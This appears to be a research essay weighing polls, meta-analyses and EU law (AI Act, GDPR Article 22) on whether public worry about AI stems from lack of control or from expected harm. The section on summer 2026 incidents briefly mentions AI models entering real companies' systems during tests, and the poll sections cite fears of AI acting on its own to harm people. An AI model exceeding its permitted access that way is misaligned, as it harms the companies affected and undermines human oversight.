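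People can want personal treatment without wanting control. A patient might want a doctor who notices what is unusual about her case but not want any say in the diagnosis. The wish for personal treatment may also overlap with expected harm. A patient who thinks an AI is more accurate for the average patient but would miss what makes her different expects it to be worse for her. The coders' ratings describe tasks in general, so they can't show what individual participants expected for themselves.

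Researchers have also reduced aversion in ways other than giving people control. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe combined 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms (*Interaction Context is Key*, 2025). The average effect was small (0.23), but changing the context in which people encountered the algorithm had a medium effect (0.55). The interventions they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither gives people more control, so a lack of control can't be the only cause of aversion.

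### AI that acts and AI that advises

Two other meta-analyses address AI autonomy more directly. One, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). Results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78 (*Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis), so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

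The same output gives average effects for different kinds of AI and different kinds of response.

| Studies in which | Number of effects | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| AI had extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI had limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| AI performed worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI performed as well as the human | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performed better than the human | 35 | −0.11 (not significant) |
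| Researchers measured feelings | 161 | −0.31 |
| Researchers measured behaviour | 131 | −0.22 |
| Researchers measured judgements, such as competence | 121 | −0.11 |

People responded more negatively to AI with extensive autonomy than to AI with limited autonomy, and this difference of 0.23 is unlikely to be due to chance. They also responded negatively to AI that performed as well as the human. If participants believed what they were told about performance, a difference in expected harm can't explain that result.

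Aversion also varied with the human alternative to AI, averaging −0.27 when that was an expert and 0.01, effectively zero, when it was an ordinary person. This is hard to reconcile with a general dread of machines and suggests that people often prefer a human because they expect expertise.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effects from about 119,000 people and found a similar average effect of −0.15. Because some features of AI tend to occur together, they used a regression to separate their effects. With perceived capability and other features held fixed, acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for AI that carries out decisions itself than for AI that only gives advice. Seeing the AI as more capable than humans raised acceptance by 0.48.

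Li and colleagues suggest that people feel uneasy about losing control to AI that acts on its own, which would support the claim. But the rival interpretation also applies here, because a person can reject an adviser's bad suggestions before they do harm.

Their measure of human involvement, which ranges from supplying data to adjusting how the AI works, had no significant effect (0.05). This seems to contradict the experiments on adjustable forecasts, but the measure mixes control with effort, and few people would miss having to supply data. Whether the AI explained how it works made no significant difference either, though only seven of the effects came from AI that did.

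These comparisons are all between different studies, and the studies of highly autonomous AI may also have involved harder tasks, more expert humans or more serious consequences. Even a careful regression cannot control for every such difference.

### Whether aversion has shrunk

Aversion seems to have declined. *Descriptive Statistics* reports an average effect of −0.33 in studies from before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014, −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year after controlling for the kinds of AI and tasks studied.

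*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, describes the decline as steady and especially marked since tools like ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The period averages look more like a single drop around 2020. The latest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so they can show little about how people responded to chatbots and nothing about how they respond to today's AI agents.

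Judgements of AI improved more than feelings about it. From 2020 onwards, people judged AI's competence and performance about as favourably as a human's (0.02), but their feelings about AI were still slightly negative (−0.17). The Korean students had a similar mixture of trust and dread towards the safer self-driving taxi. If the trend is real, it is probably due in good part to people's growing belief that AI works.

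Some of the decline may come from researchers now studying different systems and tasks, rather than from changes in people. A task that seemed suited only to humans in 2012 may not seem so today. Of the 440 effects, 397 came from studies that presented the AI only in text and just 21 came from real-world settings, so the trend mostly concerns reactions to written descriptions of AI.

### From using a tool to being subject to one

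Algorithm aversion is different from dread. A person who declines to use a model to predict test scores isn't necessarily afraid of it, and participants in the forecasting experiments risked at most losing a bonus of a few dollars or, online, 50 cents. None of those experiments measured dread. The "feelings" category in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues comes closest, but it covers emotional responses in general.

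The participants also differed from most people subject to AI because they were users deciding whether a tool would help them, and in most cases they could refuse it. The high-school students whose results they predicted had no say, and nobody asked them how they felt about the model. MIT Sloan describes a similar divide in hiring. A recruiter may think ranking CVs is an impersonal task that AI does better, while an applicant may think her own application is too personal to leave to a machine.

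People may be more averse to AI when they are subject to it than when they use it, judging by differences between areas of use. In *Descriptive Statistics*, average aversion was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.12 in business operations and management. People can rarely refuse to deal with a court or a benefits office. However, expected harm could also explain the difference, since Esade quotes Valenzuela as saying that responses are most negative where the stakes are high.

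Stakes may not be the whole explanation. Aversion was only slightly greater for tasks with serious consequences (−0.28) than for others (−0.17), the difference was not significant, and aversion was modest in healthcare (−0.19). But the figures for law and welfare are based on 28 and 15 effects, and the analysis did not record whether people could refuse the AI. Esade adds that trust rises considerably when people can override AI or opt out of its decisions. That conclusion goes beyond the results of the analysis, which compared levels of AI autonomy but had no separate category for overriding or opting out.

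The experiments with adjustable forecasts therefore support one part of the claim about AI. People like to have some say even when it barely affects the result, and expected harm alone can't explain this. The experiments could not test whether the same wish grows into dread when the stakes are high and people can't avoid the system.

Such a small amount of control might not satisfy someone with more to lose. Many forecasters were content with being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles, but people who used the simulated kiosk to apply for social housing said they valued human involvement only if it was more than symbolic. An applicant who may lose a home has a much stronger reason than a forecaster playing for 50 cents to ask whether her control would change the decision.

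## What opinion polls show about control and worry

Opinion polls include people who live with AI whether or not they chose to use it, a group that the forecasting experiments left out. Pollsters ask them directly how worried they are, how much control they have and whether they want more. The answers describe ordinary worry rather than dread, and pollsters seldom ask in detail how much harm people expect.

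### People who want both help and control

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults and found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

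When Pew asked people how much control they had over whether AI plays a part in their lives, 57 per cent answered "not too much" or "none". When it asked about control over how AI plays that part, 61 per cent wanted more and 17 per cent were comfortable with what they had. These questions roughly measure voluntariness and perceived controllability, respectively.

The same survey found that 73 per cent would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Since 61 per cent want more control over AI, at least 34 per cent of adults must want more control and also be willing to accept its help. This fits the experiments in which people let an AI agent do the work but kept the final decision.

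The 57 per cent of adults who felt little control are not necessarily the same people as the 50 per cent who were more concerned than excited, so we cannot conclude from these totals that feeling powerless causes worry. The overlap could be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent of adults. Between 12 and 88 per cent of those who felt little control could therefore have been more concerned than excited.

Pew also asked people how high they thought the risks of AI to society were, so its data might support a version of the regression described at the start. That would be more informative than the separate totals, even though the question is a crude measure of expected harm.

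A simple dislike of involuntary exposure doesn't explain some of the other answers. Seventy per cent thought AI should have at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent in identifying crime suspects, even though claimants and suspects can't refuse either. But 73 per cent wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith, and 66 per cent no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, although anyone could decline those services. Most respondents probably didn't picture themselves as the claimant or the suspect, so they may have been thinking about what AI should do to other people.

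### Concern as chatbot use rose

People who try a chatbot find that they can ignore its answers or close the window. If AI worried people mainly because it felt unfamiliar and beyond their control, concern should have fallen as more people tried chatbots.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, found that 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. The growth is approximate, because Pew changed the question and in 2024 asked it only of people who had heard of chatbots. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the answers since 2021 to the question about concern and excitement.

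| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and has stayed within two points of the new level since, even as chatbot use grew by about half.

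This doesn't prove that using a chatbot has no calming effect. Suppose that taking one up made people 20 percentage points less likely to be more concerned than excited. The extra 16 per cent of adults who did so would have lowered the national figure by only

0.16 × 20 ≈ 3 points

and other worries could easily have cancelled that out. For example, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

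Users tend to be less negative about AI than non-users. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47 per cent of all Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62 per cent of those who had seen others use it but never used it themselves. But people who dislike AI are less likely to take it up, so the difference doesn't show that using AI reassures people. Even among daily users, 48 per cent were worried about AI in an August 2026 survey, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

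Young adults use AI the most and are also the most pessimistic. In Pew's February survey, 48 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over.

Gallup found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries it polled, so American levels of worry are not universal (Chalfant (2026), *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But in the same study, wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, so heavy use may have nothing to do with the fear.

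Supporters of the claim about control could explain all this by noting that using a chatbot gives people no say over how employers or governments use AI. This lack of say would also explain why people worry more about society than about themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 31 per cent expected one on them personally. The same figures fit the rival reading equally well, since people may expect AI to harm others more than themselves.

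### Which worries come first

Polls that make people compare their worries are a stricter test of whether they find losing control of AI especially alarming. If they do, it should rank near the top.

In its 2025 survey, Pew asked the 57 per cent of adults who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues grouped the answers by reason, and some people gave more than one. The most common reason was that AI would erode human abilities and connections (27 per cent), followed by harm to accurate information (18 per cent). Concern about people's ability to control AI came third, at 17 per cent of this group, or about one in ten of all adults.

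Open questions are useful because they don't suggest the idea of control to respondents. One man in the control group wanted AI controlled because he expected harm. He wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI" and so couldn't limit the upheaval it might cause. In Civiqs (2025), another American survey with open questions, the main reason people gave for calling AI unsafe was that it produces inaccurate information.

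When asked to choose, voters leaned towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), published in July by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Voters' two biggest worries about AI were whether they could trust and rely on the models, and job losses.

The article nevertheless argues that all these worries involve control, because a worker who fears losing a job also fears losing control over a career. That is a fair description of unemployment, but defining control so broadly makes the claim nearly impossible to test. Almost any serious harm reduces a person's control over something, so if every such harm counts as a loss of control, no ranking of worries could show that people care more about harm than about control.

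For a Clearer Thinking study described by Travis M. in *What concerns people about AI?*, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns in October 2025, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, the use of AI for authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth. Ceding more and more control to AI systems ranked seventh, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans that gains the power to shape civilisation, ranked thirteenth.

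Small differences in rank mean little with 403 people, but the top three concerns were clearly ahead of both concerns about humans losing control to AI. The third concern is also about control, specifically the control that governments and other powerful groups could gain over people. As in the German ratings of AI scenarios, people seem more worried about what other people will do to them with AI than about AI escaping human control.

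The result for ceding control gives the claim some support. Participants read that humans would have "less agency and less control over decision-making and the future", with no mention of deaths, poverty or other specific damage. They were still at least somewhat concerned on average, slightly more than about bias or inequality, though they may have imagined specific damage themselves.

People who worried about one of the 16 topics also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. One would therefore expect worry about control to correlate strongly with worry about AI in general even if control had no special importance, just as worry about plagiarism or low-quality content would.

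In a September 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not their most common worry about the models (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). This danger combines loss of control with harm, so respondents may have been worried about the models acting on their own, people getting hurt, or both.

Stakes seem to matter even when people choose to hand over a task. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or driving their taxis. Expected harm explains this pattern well, as it did for the smart car and the cleaning robot.

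### Present harms and catastrophe

In the largest study to compare AI catastrophe with more immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested whether stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

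Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They then rated whether AI was likely to cause or capable of causing each type of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. Taken at face value, those ratings mean that people expected less harm from existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public is much more concerned about immediate risks, as we would expect if concern followed expected harm.

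The impact ratings are hard to take at face value, though, because a scale from 1 to 10 can't show that human extinction would be vastly worse than biased decisions. Someone who rates job losses at 8 can rate extinction at most a quarter higher. Multiplying such ratings by likelihood would badly understate the expected harm of a catastrophe, even for a person who thinks it unlikely.

The main questions were also about likelihood and impact, not worry. The experiments therefore show that people think catastrophe is less likely than present harms, but they don't show whether people worry about catastrophe more than its likelihood and size would justify.

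Reading about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These stories typically describe AI escaping human control, so the result suggests that accounts of lost control raise the harm people expect, as the rival reading predicts.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the perceived impact of these harms by 0.42 points out of 10, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment found no such fall.

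Longer explanations had less effect in the Clearer Thinking study. Half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a full description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the descriptions, on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most participants said they already knew a moderate amount about AI, so they may have learned little from the descriptions.

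Given these rankings, losing control of AI is unlikely to be the public's main worry. But none of them holds constant how much harm people expect, so lack of control could still add to their worry.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

The polls from September and October 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach and other publicised cases in which AI models entered real companies' systems during tests. These events made loss of control less hypothetical, so they might have increased worry about it.

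YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports an increase in concern in one polling series. Other repeated questions had already shown rising concern before the summer. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March poll by Quinnipiac University in which 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. The share who thought the same about education rose from 54 to 64 per cent over the same period, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).

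Polls on the pace of AI show how hard it is to detect an effect of the incidents. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 per cent held that view. The similar figures don't establish that opinion was unchanged, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the October poll gave an opinion. Without the unsure, Pew's figure would have been 75 per cent.

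Long-running poll questions show different trends. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed over those years, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that the share of voters who say AI makes them worried had fallen to around four in ten.

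Opinion shifted more clearly along party lines, and this shift may be related to democratic control. Between 2024 and 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Pew found that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest, which fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026 and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans.

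Democrats and Republicans live with the same technology, so changes in AI can't easily explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. People seem to feel better about AI when their own side is in charge of it. By September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious.

This suggests that worry depends on whether people trust those who control AI on their behalf. But Democrats may also expect AI to do more harm under a government they think will regulate it badly, and some people on both sides probably use any policy question to show what they think of the president.

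### What question wording does

Much of the variation between polls comes from their questions, and the most important difference is often whether people can choose a middle answer. The table includes the NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

| Poll | What it compared | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Concern and excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
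| Gallup, 2026 | Harm and good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Costs and benefits | 57% | None reported | 34% |
| FAI, July 2026 | Future harm and help | 39% | None reported | 42% |

The positive share in these polls ranges from 9 to 42 per cent, even though all of them date from 2026. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that negative views led in all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's result is an exception, possibly because "helpful" suggests a tool and "concerned" suggests a threat.

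Wording can change the answers within a single survey. Civiqs found that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was generally a bad thing and 35 per cent a good thing. But when it asked about AI's impact on the world, 49 per cent called it negative and only 18 per cent positive.

Leaving out a middle answer when reporting a poll can be as misleading as not offering one. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an official British survey. In it, 43 per cent thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28 per cent thought the risks were greater, and 14 per cent thought the benefits were greater. A report giving only the last two figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but omit the largest group.

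The term "AI" is vague. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February what type of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent mentioned chatbots and only 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who is "concerned about AI" may therefore be thinking of wrong answers or cheating at school rather than systems that nobody can stop. Academic research does little to resolve this ambiguity. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that the surveys and experiments almost never covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI at the centre of most fears about humanity losing control.

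Polls also measure feelings much less often than opinions. Dreksler and colleagues found that, in a database of 189 studies, 88 per cent of the questions were about what people know or believe and only 4 per cent about emotions. Even a question about emotions may not capture dread. When YouGov (2026) let Americans pick any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, the leading choices included "cautious" (54 per cent) and "concerned" (47 per cent), which can also describe ordinary wariness.

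### Why wanting control is not enough

The 61 per cent who want more control over AI in their lives are often the first evidence people mention for the claim. The figure shows less than it seems to, because saying yes to a pollster costs nothing. A person has reason to want more control whenever

reduction in expected harm + value of having a say > cost of having control

Poll respondents don't have to give up anything to say yes to more control over AI. Someone who cares only about harm will therefore say yes if control would make AI even slightly safer, and someone who expects no harm will say yes if they like having a say. Because both give the same answer, polling more people with the same question can't distinguish between these reasons.

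Pew's respondents could say that they wanted more control, were comfortable with the control they had, or weren't sure. Between 2024 and 2025, the share wanting more rose by 6 points, while the share who weren't sure fell by 5. The increase may therefore mostly reflect unsure people making up their minds rather than comfortable people becoming dissatisfied.

Polls that ask people to rate several goals separately have the same weakness, because respondents don't have to choose between the goals. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A better question would ask what people would give up for control, such as whether they would wait two weeks longer for a decision on a benefit claim in exchange for the right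 to refuse the AI. If they also said how many mistakes they expected from the AI and from an official, researchers could estimate how much of their willingness to wait came from concern about safety and how much from wanting a say.

Businesses can want control over AI for practical reasons. In the Foundation for American Innovation's research, 86 per cent of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. 56 per cent worried that competitors would benefit from AI models trained on their company's data and knowledge.

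## Demands for human oversight and opt-outs

Polls show more agreement on remedies than on feelings. For example, in an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, eight in ten respondents considered it highly important to keep AI under human control. Support for this goal was similar among Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

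Respondents did not endorse every goal the pollsters listed. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Human control therefore seems to be a real priority for respondents, though they rated protecting workers about as highly.

People can want humans to control AI without trusting those now in charge. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well. The question did not define "human control", so respondents could have been thinking of an off switch, a regulator or a ban.

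One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that he could do nothing to control AI and that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The poll can't show how concerned he would be about AI if his job were safe.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 US adults on whether they wanted a legal right to deal with a person instead of an algorithm. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) gives the results by setting.

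| Setting | Want a legal right to a human |
|---|---|
| Government | 73% |
| Education and essential services | 74% |
| Legal proceedings | 76% |
| Medical and mental health care | 79% |
| When an AI "decides against you" | 79% |

Daily users of AI and people who view it positively also wanted regulation, which surprised the researchers. A general dislike of AI therefore can't fully explain the demand for regulation. People can find a chatbot useful for their own work and still want a human judge. Similarly, many of those who accept AI's help in daily life told Pew they wanted more control over it.

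A mistake could be serious in every one of these settings, so the small variation in the percentages doesn't establish that people want a human regardless of the stakes. It would be better evidence if nearly as many people demanded a legal right to a human in a low-stakes setting, such as film reviewing.

Many people feel they lack the choice they want over AI in healthcare. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of US adults thought they had little or no say over whether their doctor or another provider used AI in their care. Another 17 per cent thought they had a great deal or quite a bit, and 14 per cent were not sure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72 per cent said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI. Patients need this information before they can opt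 out.

European evidence is similar, but much of it comes from organisations. Human control and supervision was by far the most popular aim for AI governance in the German survey of 71 scenarios. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no insight into how an algorithm made them. The paper presents the view of consumer advocates and doesn't measure how many consumers share it.

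### What people would give up for a human

A right to deal with a human usually means a longer wait or a higher price, so surveys that include such trade-offs give better evidence of demand. In the survey that Brookings reported, 39 per cent chose a human even when the algorithm was cheaper or offered a greater benefit, which suggests they were willing to give something up, at least in a hypothetical choice.

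Applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment made a real choice. Those who picked a human interviewer accepted some inconvenience to talk to a person, though some may have thought a person would judge them more kindly.

The price people accept says little about their motives unless researchers also know what errors they expect. Suppose a benefit claimant can have an AI decide her claim today or an official decide it in two weeks, and each week of waiting costs her €100. She thinks the AI wrongly rejects 3 per cent of valid claims and the official 1 per cent, and a wrongful rejection would cost her €5,000. Choosing the official then reduces her expected loss by

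(0.03 − 0.01) × €5,000 = €100

but costs her €200 in waiting. If she still chooses the official, dealing with a person must be worth at least another €100 to her. If she thought the AI wrongly rejected 6 per cent of valid claims, her expected saving would be €250, and the same choice would reveal nothing beyond a wish to avoid harm.

Benefit recipients in the Max Planck surveys were more reluctant than other citizens to give up accuracy for speed, so a national average could understate how much the people who most need a human alternative value it.

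### Three remedies

People who want "a human in the loop" may be asking for any of three remedies. Human oversight gives someone, usually an employee of the organisation using the system, control over it while it runs. An opt-out lets the affected person choose whether the AI decides her case. An appeal lets her get the AI's decision corrected afterwards.

Human oversight, opt-outs and ways to dispute a result can each exist without the others. For example, a bank may employ a clerk to check its credit model but not let customers opt out of the model or dispute its results. A hospital may let patients refuse an AI diagnosis even though nobody there can tell when the system is failing.

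Two European Union laws together contain a version of all three. The AI Act regulates AI systems as products and places most of its duties on "providers", who develop the systems, and "deployers", who use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the use of their personal data.

| Remedy | Legal basis | Who holds the power | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI Act, Article 14 | Staff of the organisation using the system | Covers only high-risk systems, and not before December 2027 |
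| Opt-out | GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Covers only decisions made solely by automated means, with three exceptions |
| Appeal to a human | GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Guaranteed for two of the three exceptions |
| Explanation, which can support an appeal | AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Gives no power to change the decision |

### Oversight belongs to the organisation

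*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar.

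The patient, claimant or job applicant gets none of these powers. Someone who dreads AI because she personally has no control over it gains only the knowledge that a stranger does. The broad definition of perceived controllability includes control by someone acting on her behalf, so it would still be met if she trusts the stranger to do that.

Article 14 justifies human oversight only by the harm it prevents. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Lawmakers who cared only about expected harm could have written the same rule, if they counted rights violations as harm.

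The strictest safeguard applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check may therefore be missing for people who have little chance of avoiding the system, such as travellers at a border or suspects in a police search.

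None of this yet binds the organisations concerned. The oversight rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act in July. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers said they postponed the rule because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

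A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, provided the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The article gives her no right to refuse the AI or have the decision reversed, but the explanation may help her challenge the decision elsewhere.

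The July amendment did not postpone this right, judging by the Act's revised timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, but it did postpone the section that classifies systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until that section applies, so the right's value before December 2027 is uncertain.

### The right to refuse

The GDPR comes closer to what the Johns Hopkins respondents wanted. Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They don't have to show that the machine is less accurate than an official. The rule therefore seems to give some weight to choice itself, though its drafters may simply have assumed that unsupervised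 machines make worse decisions.

An organisation may rely on an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for public services. A law that lets a benefits office automate its decisions must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not require those measures to include human intervention. A welfare claimant can therefore have a weaker right to it than a bank customer, even though only the bank customer can switch providers.

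The right also stops applying once a person takes part in the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. If an official reads the AI's recommendation and makes the decision, the claimant generally loses the right to refuse, however closely the official follows the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

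Oversight and refusal can therefore conflict. If an organisation adds a human reviewer, Article 22 may no longer apply to its decisions. The people affected would then lose their right to refuse, and they would be better off only if the reviewer's supervision works.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make it easier to use them.

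National governments resisted part of the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, describes a version that keeps the ban with limited exceptions. That version also clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could therefore automate its decisions without proving that it had no alternative, but customers would keep their right to human intervention afterwards.

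People may also want to keep their data out of AI development. The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object to this use of personal data. According to the April note, such a right might be hard to put into practice for technical reasons. Leaving a record out before training a model is much easier than removing the record's influence afterwards.

noyb's *AI* (2026), an article by an Austrian privacy campaign group, criticises the text that governments approved in October. By its account, companies could generally use personal data for AI without asking, and people would have only the GDPR's existing right to object in specific cases. noyb calls this "digital expropriation", which conveys its view of the issue better than it describes the law. Its objection does not depend on any particular harm, however. It would apply equally to a company that used the data safely,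 so it is an example of minding the lack of choice itself.

None of these changes is law yet. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations on a final text could begin.

### Why few people opt out

People use opt-outs far less often than they ask for them. Since 2010, the American advertising industry has put an icon on many online adverts that lets people opt out of targeting based on their browsing. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that only 0.23 per cent of American adverts on one advertising exchange went to people who had opted out, even though Americans say in surveys that they are very concerned about privacy.

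People may have been seriously concerned and still not opted out, because doing so meant noticing a small icon, understanding it and completing several steps, and their choice could disappear when they cleared their cookies. Uptake was much higher in the Philippine hiring experiment, where 22 per cent chose the human. Those applicants were asked directly, and both answers took about the same effort. The two cases differ in many other ways, including the stakes, so effort may not explain the whole difference in uptake.

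Losses at each stage can turn a common wish into a rare action. If half of a hospital's patients know that it uses AI, 40 per cent of those would prefer to refuse it, and a fifth of that group find and complete the form, the hospital will record an opt-out rate of

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 per cent

although ten times as many would have refused if somebody had asked them.

Defaults affect people's choices even when switching takes almost no effort. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate and 79 per cent when there was no default and people had to choose. Respondents in the Brookings survey likewise tended to stay with the decision-maker they had first received, whether human or algorithm.

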